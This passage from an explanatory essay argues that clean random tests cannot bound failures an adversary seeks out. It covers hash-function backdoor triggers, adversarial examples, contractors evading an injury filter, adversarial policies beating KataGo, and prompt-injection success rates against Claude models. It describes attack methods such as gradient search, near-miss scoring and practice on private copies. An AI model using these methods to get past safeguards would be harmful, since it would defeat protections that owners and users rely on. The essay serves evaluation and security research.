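The problems described so far affect policies that fail reliably in a few situations. A spread policy and a concentrated policy can have the same violation rate. The spread policy uses an internal lottery to accept a low offer with probability 1 in 10,000 in every situation. The concentrated policy, which has no lottery, always accepts a low offer in 1 situation out of 10,000, as weighted by $D$, and never accepts one in the others.

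If the tester runs each drawn situation once, both policies produce a violation with probability 1 in 10,000 per test, independently of the other tests. Their results follow exactly the same distribution, so no number of such tests favours one policy over the other. A counterparty's chances against them are very different:

| What the counterparty does | Spread policy | Concentrated policy |
|---|---|---|
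| Takes one situation from $D$ | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Makes 30,000 attempts in real negotiations | 95% | 95% |
| Makes 30,000 trial runs at home, then one real attempt with what worked | 0.01% | 95% |
| Tilts the odds by a factor of 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Chooses freely and knows the failure set | 0.01% | 100% |

The counterparty gains nothing by choosing the situation under the spread policy, because a violation is equally likely in every situation. If an offer produces a violation in a trial run, that was chance, and the same offer will almost certainly fail in the real negotiation. This holds only if the counterparty can't see the agent's random numbers. If the agent takes them from a clock that the counterparty can read, the time becomes part of the situation, and the counterparty can wait for a time when the agent will commit a violation. The spread policy is then a concentrated policy over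 a larger set of situations.

Repetition works equally well against both policies, so the owner of a spread policy should worry about how many attempts it allows. Jones and colleagues measure the two dangers separately. Their *aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one of $n$ queries produces the bad behaviour when each runs once, and their *worst-query risk* is the highest chance that any single one of those queries produces it. Over 10,000 queries, both policies have an aggregate risk of 63%. The spread policy's worst-query risk is 0.01%, while the concentrated policy's is 100% if any of the queries falls in its failure set, which happens 63% of the time.

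A tester who sees a violation can rerun the same situation, and the concentrated policy will fail again. A tester who can read the acceptance probability off the network doesn't have to wait for a violation, since the spread policy's is 0.0001 in every situation. But a policy could have a probability of 0.0001 in all 30,000 tested situations and still have an $e$ of 1 at $x^*$, so random tests can't establish that all of a policy's failures are spread.

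### Bounds for random and adaptive testers

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint from February, turns the comparison of two policies into a bound on how wrong an estimate has to be. One model is safe. The other behaves identically except on a set of trigger inputs, which has probability $\varepsilon$ in testing and at least $\delta$ in use. $L$ is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and the rest. A tester draws $m$ random inputs, observes the outputs and estimates the average harm in use. For at least one of the two models, the expected error of that estimate is at least

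$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

For the two bargaining policies, the bound is 0.24 when $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, there are 30,000 tests, the counterparty always presents $x^*$ (so $\delta = 1$), and $L = 1$. This is on a scale where the right answer is 0 for one policy and 1 for the other.

A more direct argument doubles this lower bound. When the test misses $x^*$, the tester announces the same number for both policies, and the distances from that number to 0 and to 1 sum to at least 1. Averaged over the two policies, the error is therefore at least $0.97/2$, or 0.485. Someone who skipped the test and always answered "one half" would have an error of 0.5.

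Srivastava shows that choosing each input in light of the earlier replies, instead of drawing at random, doesn't help in the worst case. The construction uses a hash function, a formula that gives every input a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and makes an input a trigger if its number is below $\varepsilon$. On all other inputs the model behaves just like the safe one, so its replies to them don't reveal where the triggers are. Each new query hits a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$, however the tester picks it, and $m$ queries find one with probability at most $m\varepsilon$. For 30,000 queries and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, that bound is 3%.

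The resulting bound on the error of an adaptive tester is

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon),$$

which in the example is about 2.4 in 10 million. (The proof leaves one condition unstated. The model must meet many more inputs in use than the tester can query, because a tester who had queried them all would know the answer.) An error that small would worry nobody. The bound contains $\varepsilon$ where the one for random testers contains $\delta$, because in this construction nobody knows where the triggers are. Every input has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger, so any distribution of inputs that somebody fixes in ignorance of the hash function hits the triggers with probability $\varepsilon$ on average, no more often than the test does. Srivastava concludes that a large gap between $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ "requires privileged deployment information".

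If one counterparty learns the location of a single trigger and the tester does not, the minimum error is again 0.485, even for adaptive testers. The tester's records for the safe and unsafe models still agree at least 97% of the time, although the true violation rate against that counterparty is 0 for the safe model and 1 for the unsafe model. The harm comes from the counterparty knowing something the tester does not. Srivastava creates this difference in knowledge cryptographically, with triggers that only the holder of a secret can construct.

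These are worst-case results, and Srivastava says they don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. An ordinary network's failures are probably less evenly scattered than a hash function's output. Any pattern in those failures would help both a tester and a counterparty who search for them.

### Where the argument does not apply

The argument holds only if the counterparty knows something about the failure set or can search for it. A greedy proposer may want a violation, but if they have never run the policy and don't know its weaknesses, they have no particular reason to try the customs declaration when wording an offer.

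A user who doesn't know the policy's weaknesses can still expose them often by chance. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that was tested in little snow and is used by someone who lives where it always snows. The car meets snow on nearly every trip, though nobody chose the snow to make it fail. This is the same problem as the clerk's, and the owner can deal with it by testing in snow.

The order of moves also matters. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker must go first. Any method of producing inputs that doesn't depend on the defender's model defines a distribution, which the defender can sample. If the proposer had to choose a way of writing offers before the owner trained and published the policy, the tester could use those offers as $D$, and the rule of three would hold for them. Publishing the weights as proof of commitment reverses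 this order, because the counterparty can then study the fixed policy before choosing anything.

The reachable set may also be small enough to check in full. If the proposer can only enter a whole number of units on a form, with no message and no history, there are 40 possible offers below 40 units. The owner can run the policy on each of them, and a clean result covers everything the counterparty could do.

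A clean test keeps some of its value where the counterparty has only limited influence over the situation, as with a tilt factor of 100 or a budget of 100 trial runs, and where the owner has independent reason to think failures are spread evenly. It keeps all of its value if the owner committed only to a rate, such as refusing 99.99% of the low offers the warehouse system generates, and nobody can interfere with that system. Some counterparties lose from a violation, and they will avoid any situations they know to be in the failure set.

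Whether anyone else can exploit the policy depends on how hard $x^*$ is to find. Haghtalab and colleagues remark that for the simplex method and similar algorithms, constructing a single hard input was difficult enough to justify its own research paper. But only one person has to do that work, because anybody can copy the input afterwards. A counterparty that can only draw at random from $D$ needs a million trial runs on average to find $x^*$. One that can work out where to look from the policy's weights, or from its replies to similar offers, needs far fewer.

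## Why a rare failure can be easy to find

The probability that $D$ gives to a failure set determines how often random draws land in it. A counterparty's success in searching for a failure depends instead on how far the failure is from a situation the counterparty already has, and on whether it can tell along the way that it is getting closer. When situations consist of many numbers, a set that random draws almost never hit can still lie close to nearly every situation. The mathematics comes from image recognition, where researchers use the term "adversarial examples" for failures that an attacker constructs.

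### Close by, and almost never hit

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, with three values per pixel, is a list of 3,072 numbers. If the classifier labels a photograph $x_0$ correctly, we can make noisy copies of $x_0$ by shifting each number by a separate random amount, drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$. The fraction of copies that the classifier gets wrong is its error rate in noise, $\mu$. If $D$ consists of these noisy copies, $\mu$ is the violation rate $p$.

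Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use $\mu$ to calculate how far $x_0$ is from the nearest error. Suppose that the classifier is linear, so that its error set $E$ is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Then only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. However long the list, that part is a single normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the classifier makes a mistake when it exceeds the distance $d$ to the boundary. This happens with probability $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $t$. Setting that equal to $\mu$ and solving for $d$ gives

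$$d(x_0, E) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $\mu$. It is negative when $\mu$ is below one half, so the distance is positive.

For an error rate of one in a million, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is about $-4.75$, so the boundary is $4.75\sigma$ away. A typical noisy copy is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ away from the original, where $n$ is the length of the list. For 3,072 numbers, that is about $55\sigma$. The nearest error is therefore almost 12 times closer than a typical noisy copy, but 999,999 copies in a million miss the error set because the noise is spread over 3,072 directions and moves a copy only about $\sigma$ along the direction that leads to the boundary. Someone who knows that direction can make the whole move along it. With a list of three numbers, a typical copy would be only $1.7\sigma$ away, and the boundary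 would be farther away than almost all of the noisy copies.

Making errors much rarer moves them only a little further away. If the error rate falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the boundary moves out to $6.0\sigma$. A counterparty that draws situations at random then needs a thousand times as many draws to find an error, but one that knows the direction only has to go 26% further.

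A neural network's boundary isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several networks trained on two standard photograph collections. For each image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of the copies wrong, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicted. In one case, the noisy copies of a panda photograph were about 31 units from the original, and a network classified 0.1% of them as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.25, and the search found one at 0.19. One network for handwritten digits didn't fit the pattern, because training had made it more robust to small changes without making it more accurate on noisy images.

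The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, implies that among all error sets with the same probability, a half-space lies furthest from a typical noisy copy. If the errors have probability one in a million, then whatever their shape, at least half of all noisy copies are within $4.75\sigma$ of an error, and 99% are within $7.1\sigma$. The theorem doesn't cover the original $x_0$, which could be further away if, say, all the errors lay in a distant shell around it.

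### Twenty million clean tests on two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) set up a task in which they knew $D$ exactly. Each input was a random point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, which had the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. A network had to classify each point by its sphere. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 10 million test points from each sphere. By the rule of three, its error rate is below 1.5 in 10 million with 95% confidence.

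They then searched for errors by starting at a random point on the inner sphere and moving it in small steps. Each step went in the direction that most increased the network's error, and they put the point back on the sphere afterward. The search found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from the start, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These errors were within the test distribution, since $D$ is uniform on each sphere and the misclassified points were as likely to come up as any others.

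Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. For a given error rate $\mu$ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single round cap, like the ice around one pole. In 500 dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a cap with a tiny share of the surface has to extend most of the way there. The greatest possible average distance is roughly

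$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which for an error rate of 1 in 10 million is 0.23. They trained 60 networks of three different designs, and whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to this limit. The dimension matters a great deal. With 100 dimensions, the search found errors at a distance of about 0.7, and with fewer than 100 it found none, though a failed search doesn't prove that there were none.

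In a variant of the experiment, anyone who has the network's weights can calculate a point it misclassifies, without searching. This simpler network squares 500 coordinates of the point, multiplies each square by a learned coefficient, and compares the sum with 1. It is perfect only if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, more than 300 of the 500 coefficients were outside that range. Another 20 million random points produced no mistakes, because at a typical point the coefficients that are too high cancel those that are too low. (The paper gives this network's error rate as both $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-11}$, and random testing would be impractical at either rate.) But if any coefficient is above 1, the network misclassifies the point where that coordinate's axis meets the inner sphere.

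### How much of this is geometry

The theorems are weaker for real photographs, which are not spread evenly over a sphere. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if each class of input sits in its own small region, well separated from the others, there is a classifier that resists small changes to the input. Their proof doesn't provide a general way to train one.

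Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated how much of the problem is due to geometry. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 photographs, they constructed an error set containing about 14% of the images. When each colour value could change by up to 8/255 of its range, only 29% of images could end up in that set. A leading hardened network with a similar error rate failed on 53% of images under attacks of that size. Geometry alone would therefore have allowed a much more robust network than this one. For handwritten digits the two figures were closer, at 8% and 11%.

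More recently, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, scaled the same photographs to several resolutions and trained 192 networks on them. The classes occupied such small volumes that a well-known bound on how often errors must lie nearby was negative and so uninformative. Errors still became easier to construct as the resolution rose. For one network trained on pictures of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change an attacker needed was a tenth as large at 400 by 400 pixels as at 64 by 64. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this comes from the data or from how the networks are built. A counterparty doesn't need to know the reason, but an owner can't infer from the theorems alone that a particular policy's failures are close.

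### What a search learns from each try

Knowing that an error is nearby isn't enough to find it. In the example with 3,072 numbers, the boundary is $4.75\sigma$ away, but a step of twice that length in a random direction reaches it less than once in $10^{100}$ tries. Random small changes therefore find errors far less often than random draws from $D$. To do better, a search has to use the result of one try to choose the next.

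Limiting a counterparty to yes-or-no answers about whether an input causes a failure protects the policy less than one might hope. In *Computational Concentration of Measure*, Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) studied inputs made of many separate parts, such as the successive messages of a conversation. Their algorithm goes through the parts in order and uses random completions to estimate how likely the input is to end up in a target set, which here would be the inputs that cause a failure. It replaces a part with the best choice available only if another choice would raise this chance by a large enough factor or the present choice would lower it by as much. For a sequence of $n$ parts and a target set that isn't too rare, the algorithm nearly always reaches the set after changing a number of parts that grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$. They also proved that a search which fixes all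 its queries in advance can need exponentially many.

But although this algorithm finds a failure close to the starting point, its running time still grows with one over the probability of the target set, so it is slow to find very rare failures. If violations occur once in a million draws, it needs about a million random completions to find the first violation, and until then every estimate is zero.

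A counterparty can find a rare failure much faster if it has a score that reveals near misses. Suppose an agent accepts an offer of 1 unit only if six features of the message are right, and each feature has ten versions. A random message gets all six right once in a million times, so with only yes-or-no answers a counterparty needs a million random messages on average. If it can see the agent's probability of accepting, and that probability rises a little with each correct feature, it can settle the features one at a time in at most 60 runs. Eshra and colleagues' estimation method, which keeps the most severe responses and varies them, is fast for the same reason. The counterparty can also get a score from the agent's wording, without seeing inside the network. If the agent answers "never" to one message and "that would be difficult for us" to another, the counterparty can guess that the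 second came closer.

A counterparty that has the weights can do better still by computing the gradient, a list of how much the score would change if each input number alone rose slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives the whole list and takes about as much computation as a few runs. Without the weights, the counterparty would have to nudge the 3,072 numbers one by one and run the network again each time. In the half-space picture, the gradient points straight at the boundary.

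Text is harder because a word can't be changed by a small amount, but the gradient can still help identify which replacements to try. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses this idea to draw inputs from a narrower distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the narrowing to estimate the output's probability under the original distribution. A counterparty needs only an example, so it can skip the correction.

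A private copy of the policy makes this search easier. In a live negotiation, a strange offer that fails may end the deal or alert the owner, and the failed attempt becomes part of the history in the agent's next situation. With a copy, the counterparty can reset the history after every run and try thousands of variations at once without the owner seeing any of them.

An owner who publishes the policy's weights to make the commitment believable also gives a counterparty the acceptance probabilities, the gradients and a copy of the policy, all of which help it search for a failure. An owner who only lets outsiders submit offers through a service reveals less and can count the attempts, but the outsiders then have to trust that the service runs the same policy that will negotiate. If the owner publishes only a test report, a counterparty has almost nothing to search with and little reason to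 believe the report.

### Failures with no path leading to them

The half-space formula and the sphere experiment measure distance as length in a continuous space, and language has no agreed equivalent. Etesami and colleagues count how many parts of an input differ, which at least makes sense for text. But inserting "not" changes one part and reverses a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing every word. Even for images, Dohmatob (2020) points out in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* that some attacks, such as erasing pixels, can't be captured by any distance. So no formula converts a violation rate of one in a million into a number of edits to an offer.

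The proposer in the bargaining example can word the offer freely, so the distance to a failure matters to a search mainly because a shorter route takes fewer steps. A search can still follow a long route to the failure if the score rises all the way along it.

A short route to a failure can be useless to a counterparty if the score doesn't change along the way. Suppose the agent accepts a low offer only when the message contains one exact sequence of ten word-pieces, and getting nine right doesn't change its acceptance probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{47}$ possible sequences. Neither the scores nor the gradients would point towards the right one, and a private copy of the agent would only allow faster guessing. Srivastava's hash-function triggers are of this kind. A counterparty can find such a failure only by luck or by being told the sequence.

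It is hard to tell from the outside whether a policy's failures are like this or a particular search has merely stalled. Several published defences for image classifiers made the gradients vanish, so standard searches stopped finding errors. Ford and colleagues tested these defences in random noise and found that the classifiers made as many mistakes as before, which showed that the errors remained even though the gradient leading to them had gone.

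## Measured gaps between random tests and chosen situations

A counterparty's gain from choosing the situation depends on the policy, and no theorem gives its size for a particular network. Several research teams have measured this gain by testing the same system first on randomly drawn situations or against ordinary opponents, and then by deliberately searching for failures.

### A filter that missed two injuries

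Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to build a story-writing system that never adds an injury. A language model generates a fourth sentence from three sentences of fan fiction. A second network, the filter, scores how likely the new sentence is to describe an injury and rejects it if the score is above a threshold. The filter is committed to blocking every injury, so any it lets through is a violation.

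The random test used 100,033 passages, each with three sentences from the story archive and one from the model. Human labellers found injuries in 2,447 of them, and the filter let 2 of those through, a miss rate of 0.08% with a 95% upper limit of about 0.26%. The filter was strict enough that it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages.

Ziegler and colleagues also paid contractors to get injuries past the filter. A contractor rewrote a passage with an injury until its score fell below the threshold, and other people checked that the injury was still there. A tool marked the words that affected the score most and suggested replacements. Contractors needed 13 minutes on average to find a failure with the tool, and 20 without it. The filter passed about 36,000 harmless passages for every injury it missed, so finding one failure by reading random passages would take about 100 hours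 at ten seconds a passage.

The comparison would be unfair if the contractors had faced a laxer filter. At an earlier stage, when Ziegler and colleagues were collecting failures as training material, they accepted any injury that scored below 0.05. The thresholds in the random test were about 0.002, which is much harder to get under. But in the timed attacks with the tool, contractors had to get below the same strict threshold as in the random test. (Their screens still showed 0.05, because the researchers had rescaled the scores.)

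Ziegler and colleagues then retrained the filter on failures that contractors and a paraphrasing program had produced. After three rounds, finding a failure took 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without. On the random test, the retrained filter again missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries. So the random test showed no difference between the two filters, although the retrained one took twice as long to defeat.

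The times depend on who is attacking and what counts as an injury. The contractors' successes against the retrained filter were milder, and the worst of a sample of ten only hinted that a character's father had died. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the attack passages, compared with 0.4% of the random ones. But when the researchers attacked their own filters with the same tool and different tactics, they got more blatant injuries through. A counterparty more skilled than the contractors might therefore need less than 26 minutes. The filter was also small by current standards, with 304 million weights, and it probably made some of its mistakes because it misunderstood the text.

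### Choosing among the test's own draws

The contractors could write passages unlike anything in the story archive. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) limited their search to situations that the random test could also have drawn.

The experiments tested ten simulated agents. Five drove a car around a randomly generated track and failed if they hit a wall. The other five controlled a human-like body with 21 joints, which started in a random posture, and failed if it fell over. The random test drew tracks or postures from $D$ until the agent failed.

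The guided search used a second network, which predicted how likely the agent was to fail from a given start. A good agent fails too rarely for a network to learn much from its failures. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on records from the agent's training, when earlier versions failed much more often. The search drew a batch of starts from $D$, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

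| Median over five agents | Random test | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: runs needed to find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving: time | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Standing: runs needed to find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Standing: time | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for standing. Even including that time, the guided search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for standing.

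For the standing agent, choosing the start raised the failure rate from 1 in 110,000 runs to 1 in 33. A counterparty with that much influence has a tilt factor of at least 3,300. If 30,000 tests without a violation had put the upper limit on the violation rate at 1 in 10,000, the upper limit with this counterparty would be about 1 in 3.

Random tests were also poor at comparing agents. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of the standing agent from different points in its training and tried to pick the most reliable. In the random tests, 36 of the 50 never failed, so these tests could not rank them. With the same number of runs, the guided method found a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked.

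A simpler search did much worse. It reran the starts that had made the agent fail during training, beginning with the most recent, and typically took about 10,000 runs to find a failure of the standing agent. One standing agent, however, no longer failed from any of those starts, so the search had to go back to random draws. The search also found no failures of the driving agents. The guided search found failures in both cases within a few dozen runs.

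These experiments were simulations. The successful search relied on training records that an owner has and a counterparty usually lacks. It also relied on the finished agent failing in much the same situations as its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues say the method would not be enough if those failures looked nothing alike.

### An opponent who builds the position

A player in a board game cannot simply present the opponent with a chosen position and has to reach it by legal moves while the opponent tries to win. A strong policy should therefore be hard to exploit in Go, where players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had beaten another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading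 professionals.

Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. KataGo looks ahead before it moves, and each look-ahead step is called a visit. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it.

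The attacker plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

Searching further ahead helped KataGo, but it still lost most games. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million, a search that takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

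Training the attacker that found this weakness took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but using the weakness afterwards took almost none. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without any help from a computer. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Those years of ordinary games were a very large test, but only of games in which nobody was trying to build a ring.

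The gap was much smaller when the attacker faced programs it had not trained against. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those results are still remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs, but a counterparty that studied only KataGo would lose most games against either program. The human expert did better, and also used the ring to beat Leela Zero.

### What happened when KataGo's defenders responded

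Wang and colleagues had found the ring after fixing an earlier weakness. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. It beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo used no look-ahead. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. A new attacker, trained against the fixed version, learned to use the ring.

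After Wang and colleagues reported the ring, KataGo's developers began to include such positions in its training. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits. Wang's team then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the training that KataGo's developers had continued to run. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker against the latest network and then training the network against that attacker. The third was a Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type. All three programs did well against earlier attacks but lost to attackers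 trained afterwards.

| Defended program | Attacker | Visits per move | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New, with a trick other than the ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New, with a variant of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New, with a variant of the ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | New, with a variant of the ring | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
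| After nine rounds | The last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | The original ring attacker, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The 4% is the most encouraging figure in the table, but one attacker's failure to improve is weak evidence that others will fail. That attacker beat the program at 512 visits, then stopped improving at 4,096 despite much more training. The last attacker of the nine rounds won 42% of its games against the same program when the program had 16 times as much look-ahead. An owner who tried only the attacker that stalled might wrongly conclude that more look-ahead had solved the problem.

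New attacks also took much less computing power to train than the defences. The attacker that won 91% of its games took 6% as much as its victim, and the one that won 81% took less than 5%. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that stays fixed takes equally little computing power. The nine-round program lost only a few games in a hundred to the attackers it had trained against. The successful ring attacks looked much the same to a human, and none was harder to avoid than another, but what the networks learned from one variant did not carry over to the next.

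### Small losses to rivals, large losses to a specialist

A poker program can lose a hand through bad luck, so researchers measure its average loss per hand, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets). A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, examined programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition that play two-player no-limit poker, in which a bet can be any size. In the 2016 competition, the top three programs beat one another by less than 24 units. Someone who saw only these results would think that no opponent could beat the leading programs by much.

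Lisý and Bowling built an opponent with full access to the strategy of the program it was playing. The opponent could look up how likely the program was to fold, call or raise with each possible hand. After each bet, it used these probabilities to work out which hands the program probably held, then chose the reply with the best expected return. It looked only one action ahead and assumed that nobody would bet again.

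Even this short-sighted opponent won between about 3,300 and 5,100 units per hand from each of four competition programs. Each program would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. These winnings are lower limits, since an opponent that planned further ahead could win more. The winner of the 2016 competition was not among the four.

Most of the loss came from a shortcut the programs shared, which was to sort similar hands into groups and play every hand in a group the same way. Because the strongest programs all used this shortcut, matches between them were probably a poor way to expose the weakness. The tournament also didn't rank the programs by how much they could lose. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but lost more to the specialised opponent.

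The result of a search can depend heavily on which actions the searcher considers. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but had planned for only a few bet sizes. An attacker limited to those bet sizes lost 536 units per hand, but one that could choose among 56 bet sizes won 2,403. An owner who had run only the narrower search might have taken the attacker's heavy loss as proof of safety.

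Lisý and Bowling's method found no weakness in one poker program. *DeepStack* (2017) describes this program, which works out its strategy afresh at each decision instead of looking it up in a precomputed table. The program beat a group of 33 professional players by 492 units per hand over 44,852 hands. Lisý and Bowling's method, tried with various sets of bet sizes, lost to it by more than 350 units per hand. *DeepStack* acknowledges that a search that looks further ahead might still find weaknesses. The paper proves a limit on what any opponent could win from an idealised version of the program, but the proof does not cover the version that played, which considered only a few bet sizes so that it could keep up with humans. Even so, the method had won thousands of units per hand from other programs, so its loss here suggests that DeepStack was at least much harder to exploit.

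### One attempt or a hundred

Language-model agents read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in this material to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Tests of prompt injection rarely report how often the agent misbehaves without an attack. They usually compare the success rate of a single attempt with that of an attacker who tries many times.

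In the public competition that *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 language models to break rules set for them. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Attacks hidden in third-party material were much more successful than attacks in the user's own messages, with average success rates of 27.1% and 5.7%. (These averages are calculated differently from the 3.4% and can't be compared with it directly.)

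The organisers built a benchmark from a selection of the attacks. Although the success rate per attempt had been low in the competition, the selected attacks triggered close to 100% of the forbidden behaviours at least once in most models, with ten attempts per behaviour. They also worked on two models that had not been in the competition, so an attacker can reuse attacks that other people found without repeating the 1.8 million attempts.

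A later competition had similar overall results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each model faced the same number of attempts, about 100 succeeded even against Opus 4.5. The paper's release also includes 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a model that anyone can download, but on none of the closed models, so practising on a freely available model doesn't always help an attacker against a closed one.

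The success rate per attempt depends on where the attempts come from, just as the violation rate depends on $D$. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark of very strong attacks by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, about nine times the rate in the competition. The attacker succeeded within ten attempts 33.6% of the time, and within 100 attempts 63% of the time. On the same benchmark, attack success rates against some rival models were as high as 92%.

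The table compares figures for four Claude models with the formula for repeated draws, $1-(1-p)^k$, with $p$ set to the one-attempt success rate. The Opus 4.6 result comes from Anthropic's system card, the test report published with the model in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, this result is for an agent that works through a graphical interface, without extra safeguards. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from a newer Gray Swan benchmark and appear in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

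| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

In every row, the measured rate is lower than the formula predicts, probably because the models' failures are spread unevenly across targets. Attacks on some targets succeed after a few attempts, while attacks on others fail all 100 times. An attacker with a single fixed target therefore gains less from repeated attempts than the per-attempt rate implies, but an attacker who can choose among targets can concentrate on the weak ones.

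On the Gray Swan benchmark, a counterparty's single real attempt against Opus 4.5 has a 4.7% chance of success. Practising on a private copy first could raise that chance to as much as 63%, provided that what worked on the copy works again.

The results also depend on the kind of task. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. On the graphical interface, the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An owner who had tested only the coding agent would have seen no failures and had no warning about the graphical interface.

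### Where the gap has narrowed

The July 2026 results for Opus 5 are much better than those of earlier models. According to Schneier on Security, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company on the same benchmark, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. If those scenarios were independent random draws, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of 2.3% on the success rate of attacks like those tested.

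According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, the newer Gray Swan benchmark uses 1,130 attack patterns, chosen because they work widely, in 28 scenarios. A score on a fixed collection of attacks is the violation rate on a particularly hostile $D$. It is much more informative than a score on ordinary messages but doesn't bound what an attacker could do after studying Opus 5 itself. The defended versions of KataGo also had excellent records against existing attacks. Whether Opus 5 would hold up better than they did against new attacks is an open question. The earlier Go results are a reason for caution, but they don't predict the answer.

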